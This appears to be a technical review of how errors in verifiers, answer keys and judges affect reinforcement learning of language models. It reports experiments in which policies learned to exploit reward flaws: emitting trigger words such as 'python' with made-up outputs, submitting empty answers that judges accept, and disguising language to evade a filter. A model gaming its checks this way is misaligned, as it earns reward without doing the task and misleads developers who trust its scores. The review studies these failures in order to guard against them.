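In GRPO, a path's fitness is its expected advantage multiplied by its current probability. All correct paths have the same advantage, so the most common one has the highest fitness and eventually displaces the others. The probabilities of the wrong paths become more equal as their total shrinks. Random error multiplies the speed of all these changes by the same factor, so in this model it doesn't change which correct path ends up dominating, as long as J stays positive.

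### How much slower is slower?

Rad and colleagues find that at any positive J, training reaches the same endpoint as it would with clean rewards, but takes longer. As a rule of thumb, a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps needed.

This rule is exact for Dr.GRPO in their model. For GRPO, a numerical solution of the equation shows that the delay depends on the stage of training and the kind of error. For each verifier with a J of 0.6, the table gives the time needed as a multiple of the time with clean rewards. The rule would give 1.7 for every entry.

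| Verifier | From 10% to 90% correct | From 90% to 99% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 20% of all verdicts | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Rejects 40% of correct answers | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Accepts 40% of wrong answers | 1.7 | 1.3 |

When rewards are clean, their standard deviation shrinks as wrong answers become rare, and dividing by it magnifies the signal from the few that remain. False negatives prevent this because some answers would be rejected even under a perfect policy. The rewards therefore keep varying, and the last mistakes get no extra weight. False positives don't have this effect late in training, when hardly any wrong answers are left to accept.

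A run that needs five times as long to gain its last nine points will usually end before it gains them, and its learning curve will look like a plateau. In this respect, the difference between slowing learning and changing where it ends up matters less when a developer has a fixed budget.

Experiments with random errors on long sums fit the theory fairly well. Egashira and colleagues tested random false positives and random false negatives separately, at rates of up to 50%, and found that moderate rates delayed training without significantly changing final performance. Gupta and Joshi point out one exception, the model OLMo3-7B, whose final performance was lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The runs made only one pass through the data, so the false negatives could have delayed training too much for the model to catch up before the run ended.

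### Why flipping a whole group does less damage

Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage because each reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*. Each answer's distance from the group average changes sign but stays the same size, and the standard deviation doesn't change.

If this happens with probability *f*, an answer keeps its clean advantage in a share 1 − *f* of cases and gets the opposite in a share *f*. As Plesner and colleagues show, the average is:

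expected advantage = (1 − 2*f*) × clean advantage

When *f* is 20%, 60% of the signal remains. This is true for any group size and any prompt difficulty, because every noisy group has the same standard deviation as the clean one.

Flipping the rewards of individual answers produces the same expected rewards but different expected advantages, because GRPO normalizes each noisy group separately instead of first averaging the rewards over all possible errors. The errors in each group change the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

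In a group of eight answers with one correct, the correct answer's advantage is 2.65 if the verifier makes no errors. If the verifier flips all eight rewards together 20% of the time, the average advantage falls to 1.59, or 60% of its original value. If it flips each reward separately at the same rate, the average falls to 1.26, or 48%, because in most groups at least one of the seven wrong answers also gets a reward, which lowers the correct answer's advantage. The measured difference between the two kinds of flip is in the same direction, though other factors may also have contributed to it.

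Even two kinds of group error that preserve the same average signal can differ in variance. When Plesner and colleagues varied the error rates for failures and passes separately, they replaced the single draw that reverses a whole group with one draw for the failures and another for the passes. At error rates of 20%, the single draw leaves 80% of groups intact and reverses 20%. The two draws leave 64% intact, reverse 4%, and make all rewards equal in the other 32%, which then provide no learning signal. Both methods keep 60% of the signal on average, but the variance of the advantages is half as large with two draws.

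The identity fails when random flips don't affect part of the reward, as with the penalty for a missing code block in their experiments. Even at a flip rate of 50%, an answer with a code block has an expected reward of 0.5 from its tests, while an answer without one gets −0.25, so the policy can still learn to write a code block.

### Why a KL penalty changes the destination

Rad and colleagues' "rate, not fate" claim assumes unlimited training without a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues keep a KL penalty of fixed weight β, and they prove that random flips then permanently lower the accuracy that training reaches. Both results are correct and do not conflict, because they describe different objectives.

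Their proof treats training as a series of rounds. In each round, the policy maximizes its expected advantage minus β times its distance from the original model. The best policy has a simple form, in which "odds" means the odds of a correct answer:

new odds = original odds × *e*^(gap ÷ β)

The gap is again J ÷ σ, computed from the previous round's policy. Random error makes the gap smaller at every level of accuracy, so accuracy is lower after every round than it would be with clean rewards, and it levels off at a lower value. As long as J is positive, the exponent is also positive, so the policy stays better than the original model.

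In Dr.GRPO, multiplying the reward by J while leaving the penalty unchanged is the same as training on clean rewards with a penalty weight of β ÷ J. When J is 0.2, the penalty is effectively five times as heavy.

The theorem gives the direction of the loss but not its size. Suppose the original model is right 10% of the time and the verifier flips 20% of its verdicts. With a heavy penalty, β = 1, the GRPO formula gives a final accuracy of 45% with clean rewards and 28% with noisy ones. With β = 0.04, the weight that *DeepSeekMath* used, both are practically 100%. In this idealized setting, moderate noise barely lowers final accuracy when the penalty is light.

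The theorem alone therefore does not easily explain the losses that El Mansouri and colleagues measured, unless their penalty was heavy. Gupta and Joshi note that the runs lasted a fixed number of passes through the data, and that restoring the clipping in a short test raised the noisy result by about six points. The losses may have come partly from delayed learning and partly from unstable updates.

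Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the penalty from their own equation. When they add a KL term, *p* settles between 0 and 1 instead of going all the way to either, at the point where the pull of the reward balances the pull of the original model. For a positive J, this point moves toward zero errors as the penalty gets lighter, approaching their first result, which had no penalty. For a negative J, the policy still ends up worse than the original model, but the penalty keeps it from losing the ability completely.

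### Where real training departs from the equations

The equations describe average updates, but real groups are small, so individual updates fluctuate around that average. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift, the random changes in gene frequencies in a small population. The fluctuations shrink only with the square root of the group size, so halving them takes four times as many answers. They matter most when J is near zero and there is little systematic push. A policy trained on coin-toss rewards therefore wanders, which may partly explain why Plesner and colleagues' four runs at 50% flips ended so far apart.

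Clipping causes a different discrepancy. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not change the average movement if the steps are small enough that the probabilities never reach the limits. Once the probabilities reach them, the average movement also includes the pull back toward the permitted range that Plesner and colleagues derived. The factor 1 − 2*f* is therefore exact on the first update after the policy writes its answers, but not always when the algorithm reuses those answers for further updates. The pull remains even at a flip rate of 50%, where the rest of the expected signal is zero.

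A smaller gradient also doesn't necessarily produce a smaller step. Plesner and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. If every gradient shrank to 60% of its length, Adam's steps would stay nearly the same size. Under Adam, noise slows learning mainly because successive updates vary more in direction and partly cancel. J still indicates which way the policy moves on average, but 1 ÷ J is only a rough guide to how much longer training takes.

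Finally, the equations treat each prompt as a separate problem, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. The equations therefore leave out how learning from one prompt can help or hurt performance on another.

### The assumption that carries the result

Every step above assumes that, for a given prompt, the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. This assumption lets Rad and colleagues describe what happens to thousands of different wrong answers with a single number, *p*. Methods that correct the gradient for known error rates, such as the one by Cai and colleagues, assume the same kind of noise model.

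El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows error rates to differ between prompts, and the derivation then holds for each prompt with its own J. If J is 0.9 on most prompts and −0.2 on a few, the average is still high, but training steadily pushes the policy toward wrong answers on those few.

The rates must be the same for all wrong answers to the same prompt. If they differ, subtracting the group's average no longer cancels the false-positive rate of each wrong answer. The expected advantage of a wrong answer then has the same sign as its acceptance rate minus the group's average acceptance rate. On a hard prompt, where the verifier accepts few answers overall, a wrong answer can be above average with a low acceptance rate. Training will then make it more common, even if J for the prompt as a whole is close to 1.

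## What happens when the model can learn to trigger the errors?

The equations for random error hold only if the verifier is equally likely to accept every wrong answer to a prompt. Egashira and colleagues broke that condition on purpose. They trained the same two models on the same task with a range of flawed verifiers, some of which made random errors and others systematic ones.

### One task, many flawed verifiers

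The task was to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, taken from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with their answers. Having the answers let the researchers track the true reward at every step while training on a flawed verifier's rewards.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO. In each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models started at a true reward of roughly 20% and reached about 90% when trained with clean rewards.

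Besides flipping rewards at random, they added several systematic errors. One rule rejected correct answers that contained the code that opens a displayed formula, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. A third rejected correct answers written in English. Two other rules produced false positives. One accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and the other accepted any output that contained a chosen word.

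The table shows the trained models' accuracy on 500 new questions. Before training, accuracy was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| The verifier's error during training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
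| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without it | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

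The four systematic false positives at the bottom did far more damage than anything above them. Three led to a plateau and one to a collapse. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main runs with three random seeds, with two other algorithms and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The scores varied, but the plateaus and the collapse recurred, except that one near-miss run with Dr.GRPO started to decline slightly after about 200 steps.

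### Why one keyword stalled training and another wrecked it

When the verifier accepted near misses, the policy learned to produce them. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 1. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the policy stopped improving.

Such a plateau can leave the model's abilities mostly intact. After training with "Certainly", Qwen still got at least one of 16 tries right on 90.0% of the questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. It could solve almost everything that the cleanly trained model could, but less reliably. OLMo did worse with near misses, as its score for 16 tries ended around 70%, below the untrained model's 75.8%. It could no longer solve some problems that it had occasionally solved before.

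The scores may overstate how much the policy learned before it stalled. Sampling the untrained Qwen model at a lower temperature, which makes it choose its likelier words more often, raises its accuracy from 20.6% to 53.3%. Part of the rise to 64% may therefore come from the model becoming more consistent rather than better at arithmetic.

Either keyword guaranteed a reward, while an ordinary attempt at the start of training earned one only about a fifth of the time. In both cases the policy learned to write the keyword nearly always. After "Certainly", the model still worked through the problem as usual, but with "python" it wrote a short program, which was never run, and made up the output. In the example that Egashira and colleagues print, the made-up output is −33.054 and the right answer is 79.637.

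Once nearly all outputs contain the keyword, the policy's accuracy is the accuracy of those outputs. Outputs with "Certainly" were about as accurate as the model's arithmetic had become by then. Outputs with "python" were almost never correct, and because the verifier accepted everything, correct answers earned no extra reward to steer the policy back toward accuracy.

### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues turn this explanation into a number that they can compute before training. Take a sample of the untrained model's outputs, score them with an error-free verifier, and calculate each output's advantage from those scores. Then average over the outputs that contain the trigger:

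conditional advantage of a trigger = sum of the true advantages of the outputs containing it ÷ number of those outputs

In a group of eight answers with two correct, a correct answer has a true advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If four answers contain the trigger, including both correct ones, the trigger's conditional advantage is (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) ÷ 4, or 0.58. If only two contain it and both are wrong, it is −0.58. A trigger unrelated to correctness has a conditional advantage near zero. The calculation does not involve the flawed verifier.

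To test the idea, the researchers needed many triggers, so they used three-word phrases that OLMo already wrote. They sampled 10,240 outputs and looked for phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. After they dropped phrases with symbols or digits, 149 remained, 30 with a positive conditional advantage and 119 with a negative one. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119, using a verifier that accepted any output containing that model's phrase. Each run lasted up to 300 steps.

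Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage belong to ordinary worked solutions, such as "add 740.756 to the result". They spread together with correct arithmetic until the verifier accepted everything and training stalled. Their initial frequency made little difference.

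The other two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, and their starting frequency decided how the runs ended. "Let me verify" died out, and the policy learned to solve the sums without it, finishing about as well as with clean training. The run with "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt, ended at 2%. The model learned to produce the phrase, then repeated the prompt over and over and never gave an answer.

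Moya and colleagues have a theory that fits this contrast, though they derived it for plain reward maximization and not for GRPO. They track *q*, the share of accepted outputs that are really errors, and show that it grows whenever

leakage + *q* × *D*² > 0

Here *D* measures how far apart two directions of change in the model are, the one that makes accepted errors more likely and the one that makes correct answers more likely. The second term can't be negative, and it gets stronger as accepted errors become more common. Leakage is positive if the change that turns rejected outputs into correct ones also favors accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if learning the task works against the errors. While *q* is small, negative leakage can outweigh the second term, and accepted errors become less common. Above some level of *q*, accepted errors become more common, which strengthens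 the second term and increases them further.

In a small simulation with a fixed set of possible responses, Moya and colleagues changed only the starting value of *q*. Correctness improved throughout at 0.1, improved and then declined at 0.3, and declined from the start at 0.5. A rough calculation allows the two phrases to be compared with these values. OLMo was right about 16% of the time at first, so outputs with "reason step by" could make up as much as 44% of all accepted outputs, and outputs with "let me verify" at most 27%.

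Each point in the phrase experiment is a single run, and "rare" there means about 5% of outputs, so the experiment is weak evidence about a trigger that appears once in ten thousand outputs. Conditional advantage also leaves out how often the trigger works. When Egashira and colleagues made "python" trigger the reward error only 80% of the time, Qwen's true reward first fell and then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and training went almost as well as with clean rewards. The conditional advantage of "python" was the same in all these runs, but a correct answer now earned more on average than the trigger did. Even a trigger that always works can only match the reward for a correct answer, and one that works half the time earns less than any policy that gets more than half of its sums right.

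### Do the same factors matter outside arithmetic?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions, using a judge to score its open-ended answers. They biased the judge by adding a bonus to its score whenever an answer had a favored feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature was rare and the policy never adopted it.

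The time until exploitation ranged from 68 to 478 steps. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio, where 1 means no association. On instruction following, the favored words had an odds ratio of 1.09 and the policy exploited them by step 116. Self-praise had an odds ratio of 0.53, and the policy took until step 478 to exploit it. In the other runs too, the policy exploited features sooner when they were more strongly associated with good answers. Conditional advantage would predict this pattern, but there were only six runs and the researchers didn't vary the odds ratio themselves.

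Starting frequency has had a more direct test. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked with the existing weaknesses of seven judge models, which accept some empty answers to maths problems, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, almost never wrote such things. In 174,760 sampled responses they found 19. So they first fine-tuned it to produce 14 of these patterns at different rates, which let them change the frequency of a pattern while the judge stayed the same. For each pattern they calculated its *exposure*:

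exposure = share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern × share of them that the judge accepts

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Predicting that pattern from the judge's acceptance rate alone would have been correct in only 6. In three control runs without the special fine-tuning, the policy exploited no patterns.

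Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the early answers to hard problems and about two thirds of the early answers to easy problems. Because accepted answers are rarer on hard problems, an empty answer that is accepted on a hard problem gets about 2.6 times the advantage it would get on an easy problem.

Exposure predicts which weakness the policy finds first, but not what happens afterwards. In several runs, a second pattern later displaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Frequency also predicts timing poorly once other settings change. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole and noted when half of all outputs exploited it. Some policies that started with more exploitation took longer to reach that point than others that started with less.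 Even for the same starting policy, the timing changed with the learning rate, the number of outputs per problem and the order of the problems. Putting easy problems first tended to make the policy reach that point sooner. Deng and colleagues suspect that this is because the hard problems then come at the end, where few correct programs compete with the exploit.

### A stricter verifier that did more harm

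One of Egashira and colleagues' results is hard to explain with any measure that counts errors. They changed the verifier that accepts near misses so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. The new verifier accepts no wrong answer that the old one rejected, so it makes fewer mistakes on any given set of outputs. Yet both models did worse with it, especially OLMo.

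The likely reason is that a one-sided rule pushes the model's answers in one direction. Suppose the right answer is 79.637 and the tolerance is 10%. The symmetric rule accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and the middle of that range is the right answer. A policy whose arithmetic is a little unreliable does best by aiming there, so near misses on either side cancel out. If the rule accepts only answers that are too high, the range runs from 79.6 to 87.6 and its middle is 83.6, so the safest policy is to overestimate. Egashira and colleagues also explain that a one-sided rule teaches the model to guess high or low, but they did not test this explanation separately.

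The symmetric rule is systematic too, but like random error it favors no direction.

### Why a low starting error rate is no protection

Developers usually check whether a verifier is good enough by running it on a sample of outputs and counting the mistakes. This works when the errors are random, because the error rates stay constant and can be used to calculate J, which gives a forecast under Rad and colleagues' theory.

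When the policy can trigger errors, the error count describes only the first step of training, because the policy then changes the error rate in the direction that increases its reward. Egashira and colleagues' verifier could start with a very low false-positive rate and training could still collapse completely, while a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered OLMo's score by six points. Making the symmetric tolerance for near misses ten times as wide changed the final scores by only two to four points.

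Moya and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to replace a row of digits according to given rules, and used a verifier that checked only the last two digits of the answer. The prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were wrong, so copying the hint always passed the verifier. They had first fine-tuned the model on a mix in which 30% of the examples were correct and 30% copied the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

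A verifier that is harmless for one policy can also make another collapse. Egashira and colleagues tested their errors on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so the rule that had made both base models collapse had no effect. But the near-miss rule, which had only stalled the base models, now caused a collapse at every tolerance except 0.01%. The researchers think this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding closeness gave it no reason to improve.

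A judge that is more accurate on a fixed test set can still be easier to exploit. The judges Lyu and colleagues used included a small reasoning model and a version of it fine-tuned to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. This happened because fine-tuning had made the judge more willing to accept a lone bracket or "Thought process:" as a correct answer.

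Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete record of training looks the same whether the accepted outputs are right or wrong. Monitoring the training run is therefore not enough, and someone has to check some of the outputs by other means.

### Rejecting correct answers

Systematic false negatives did much less harm. When the verifier rejected correct answers with the formula code, both models stopped using the code and learned arithmetic, ending within half a point of clean training. When the verifier instead rejected correct answers without the code, Qwen again lost almost nothing, but OLMo lost nine points.

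In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at first, so the false-negative rate was close to 1 and the policy got almost no reward. But the verifier accepted a few answers, and training reinforced them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in odd ways so that the language-identification software did not classify its answers as English. Both models then improved at the math problems, though later than in the other runs.

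The effect is mild because a verifier that errs only by rejecting correct outputs never accepts a wrong one, so the policy can get the full reward only with a correct output in a form the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts some wrong outputs, the policy can also get the full reward by producing those, which may be easier.

This argument holds only if the verifier accepts some form of correct answer and the policy finds it. If a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, such as geometry, the policy gets no signal there, and its performance in that domain can at best stay the same. A true reward that measures only whether the answer is correct also misses some of the harm. Someone who asks a question in English and gets a correct answer in Chinese would consider that more than a delay.

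Egashira and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in a verifier that accepted any output containing "Certainly" but rejected everything in English. This did less damage to Qwen, only delaying its learning, because a model that answers in Chinese doesn't write "Certainly". OLMo, which repeated English words, collapsed completely, although "Certainly" alone had only stalled its learning.

### Is bias worse than variance?

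These experiments strongly support the claim for false positives that a policy can easily produce, but they don't support it for bias in general. Some of the best evidence against the general claim comes from Egashira and colleagues themselves.

One verifier accepted any output whose length fell within a certain range. This error is entirely systematic, but the models had trouble controlling their length precisely enough to trigger it reliably. In most runs the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed, as it would be under random error. The exception was a range around 300 tokens, where output length settles under clean training anyway. With that range, the false-positive rate climbed higher and training levelled off early. The "Let me verify" bias had no consequences, and neither did the "python" bias for the instruction-tuned model. Among false negatives, the order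 was reversed for OLMo, with random errors doing more harm than biased ones. Rejecting half of its correct answers at random left it at 80.0%, below both runs with a formatting rule.

It is unclear how far the severe results carry over to real training. Decimal sums are a simple task, and the researchers chose triggers that always worked and took one word to write. A real verifier's weaknesses may be harder to find, work only sometimes, or interfere with each other. Gupta and Joshi built their review on the distinction between random and systematic errors, but they took that distinction from this one set of experiments. On the other hand, the models were small and trained for only 500 steps, so a stronger model trained for longer could find triggers that these models missed.

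At least one set of reward errors that nobody planted did little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), as summarized in *Checking the Checkers*, followed a model trained on programming tests that passed some wrong programs. These errors raised the training reward, but accuracy on separate tests stayed the same. The wrong programs were genuine attempts at the tasks and had no common feature that the policy could learn to exploit.

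## What damage do the errors of real answer keys, checkers and judges do?

Wrong answer keys do more harm than those leaky tests did. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked whether the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier dataset were wrong, then measured the damage.

### Keys that were less wrong than they looked

The dataset came from *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with the model's own wrong answers as the key. They reported that its MATH-500 score came within 5% of the score from training on correct answers. But Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases the checker had marked a right answer wrong because it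 was written in a different notation.

Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. A rule-based checker compared the dataset's answer with that list, and GPT-5 judged the answers the checker did not match. They inspected samples of 100 verdicts by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until a new sample contained no errors. They then removed the 16.4% of problems whose dataset answers were judged correct, which left 12,769 problems.

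That is a smaller share than the first sample suggested. If 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time. The last hand check makes it unlikely that many correct answers remain, but some may.

### What truly wrong keys cost

Zhu and Kang trained the same model with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500 and on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC, some of which were newer than the model. When every answer key was wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC than it did after training on clean keys. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

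For comparison, Zhu and Kang trained a model by rewarding any output that put its final answer in the requested format, right or wrong. The model trained on wrong keys scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than the model rewarded only for format. The rest of the gap between the model trained on wrong keys and the one trained on clean keys is the improvement that a correct key would have added.

The damage is clearer when the model gets several attempts at each problem. On a single attempt, the model trained on wrong keys still beat the untrained model, but with more attempts it fell behind by up to 6.1 points, so it could no longer solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally. Its solutions were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens (words or pieces of words) on AIME, compared with 1,343 after clean training.

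Random keys were much worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up scoring 6.7 to 27.8 points lower than before training, even though they stopped the run early. A random number should hardly ever match an output, and a group without a match doesn't change the policy, so the damage may come from the strong effect of the rare matches. In a group of 16, a single accepted answer gets an advantage of 3.87, whatever reasoning led to it. The model's own wrong answers tend to come from an attempt at the problem, so rewarding them may preserve more of what the model can do.

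### How a model's own mistakes differ from random flips

A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, while random flips reward different ones at different times. When the wrong keys are the model's own mistakes, the policy already tends to write the keyed answers, so many of the keys are what Yang and colleagues call active labels from the start.

Random flips and wrong answer keys affect Youden's J differently on individual problems. Randomly flipping 40% of rewards gives every problem a J of 0.2, so more training helps on all of them. If 40% of the keys are wrong instead, J is 1 on the 60% of problems with correct keys. On a problem with a wrong key, the verifier rejects every correct answer, so J is zero if the policy never writes the keyed answer and negative if it does. More training then makes the policy better at most problems and worse at some.

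Zhu and Kang describe the result as a confirmation bias loop. The model earned 149% more reward on average from its own mistakes than from correct keys, because the mistakes were easier for it to produce. Its outputs also became less varied, with 9% lower *entropy*, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. A policy that tries fewer alternatives is less likely to find the correct solution.

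This partly explains why other researchers found training robust to noise. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the kind of noise, with random flips producing the robust results and wrong labels that follow the model's own errors producing the destructive ones. The percentages also mean different things, since flipping 100% of rewards would give a J of −1 and teach the model to be wrong, whereas with 100% wrong keys the model still improved slightly on single attempts.

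At moderate error rates, the losses are fairly close. With half of the keys wrong, five variants of GRPO ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training, and plain GRPO did about as well. When Lv and colleagues flipped rewards on 40% of questions, their model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500. The comparison is rough because the models and algorithms differed, but "robust" and "destructive" are partly different labels for losses of similar size.

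Zhu and Kang attribute Shao and colleagues' smaller loss to the correct answers in the old dataset, but by their own figures, those answers probably explain only part of the difference. The loss grows by about 0.9 points for every additional 10% of keys that are wrong, so having 16% of the keys correct should reduce it by about 1.5 points, while the two reported losses differ by about four points. Differences in training or chance may account for the rest.

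### Human errors in database queries

People make different mistakes from models, so Zhu and Kang also tested errors that human annotators had made. The task was to translate questions into SQL, a database query language. They took 600 random training items from BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher corrected each item and another checked the correction. They found errors in 372 items (62%).

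They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on either the original or the corrected items, and tested them on a corrected benchmark. Training on the original items instead of the corrected ones lowered scores by 5.7 to 12.1 points. These are among the largest models in any experiment on reward errors, so the problem doesn't disappear with size.

The errors could lower the score in two ways, and the comparison doesn't separate them. A model that misreads a question in the same way as the annotator gets rewarded for it and so learns something false. If no output matches the faulty query, the model learns nothing from the item, and a set with 372 such items has only 228 useful ones left.

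### Checkers that reject correct answers

The software that compares answers with the key makes mistakes even when the key is perfect. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on problems from four maths datasets. Over 99% of the answers that the checkers accepted were correct (their *precision*), but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average (their *recall*). Rule-based checkers may not recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours, or that 0.5π is 90° in a geometry problem.

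Recall fell to 78% on the most difficult dataset and below 60% on general science questions. It also fell as the models that wrote the answers got stronger, because strong models solve problems with more complicated answers. The software's settings also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers.

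Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had two language models regrade 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models considered 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. That makes roughly 87,000 wrongful rejections among about a million sampled answers. The checker's false-negative rate, the share of correct answers it rejected, was therefore about one in ten.

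The rate was higher during training on hard problems, where the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all outputs. Early on, it rejected every answer in half of the groups, although only 35% of groups had no correct answer. In the other 15% of groups, the policy had produced at least one correct answer but learned nothing from it.

To measure the damage, Xu and colleagues trained two models with the checker alone, then again with TinyV added, a small language model that rechecked every answer the checker rejected.

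| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, rechecked | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues put together because their answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Xu and colleagues trained on problems where the checker was known to reject correct answers, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary data. But a rule-based checker also graded the other three tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement there.

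Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker and had a judge model recheck the answers the rules rejected. The average score over six maths tests peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, and longer training did not close the gap.

If these false negatives were random, a recall of 86% would mean a J of about 0.86 and a short delay. They probably do more damage because they are concentrated on certain problems. A policy can stop using a format that the checker rejects, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. It can do much less to avoid rejection when the answer key contains words or unusual notation that the checker can't match. For such a problem, J may be close to zero even if the average across problems is high.

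### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Test suites tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP problems. Five runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and five used automatically generated tests, about a hundred per problem. The paper preregistered its main analysis and set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless.

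Programs earned 8.37 points more reward under the original tests. Models trained on those tests scored only 0.20 points lower on separate problems, and a loss of more than 0.75 points is statistically unlikely. But training with either suite improved scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be a large part of the benefit.

About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite. An examination of all 2,821 failed programs confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because the additional tests rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. Making a test suite stricter can therefore replace false positives with false negatives. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which language models wrote tests to repair a suite, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

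In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups. Yet false positives' share of rewarded programs barely changed over 400 steps. It also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a moderate increase could have gone undetected in one of them. Before this training, the models already produced the same wrong outputs on these problems. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

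The errors were concentrated on a minority of problems. Before training, 16 sample programs per problem had revealed weak tests on some problems. On those problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs were incorrect, compared with 2.1% on the others.

These were small models writing short programs, and a more capable policy might find more. In an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated attacker searched for wrong repairs that pass the tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, it succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one try and 28.5% with more tries. Nobody has yet trained a policy on such tasks to see whether it would learn to produce wrong repairs that pass.

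### Judges that accept too much

Gupta and Joshi also collect error rates for judges and reward models. J is easy to calculate from them:

| Verifier | Task | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medical questions | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
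| Weak judge with a rubric | Science questions | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
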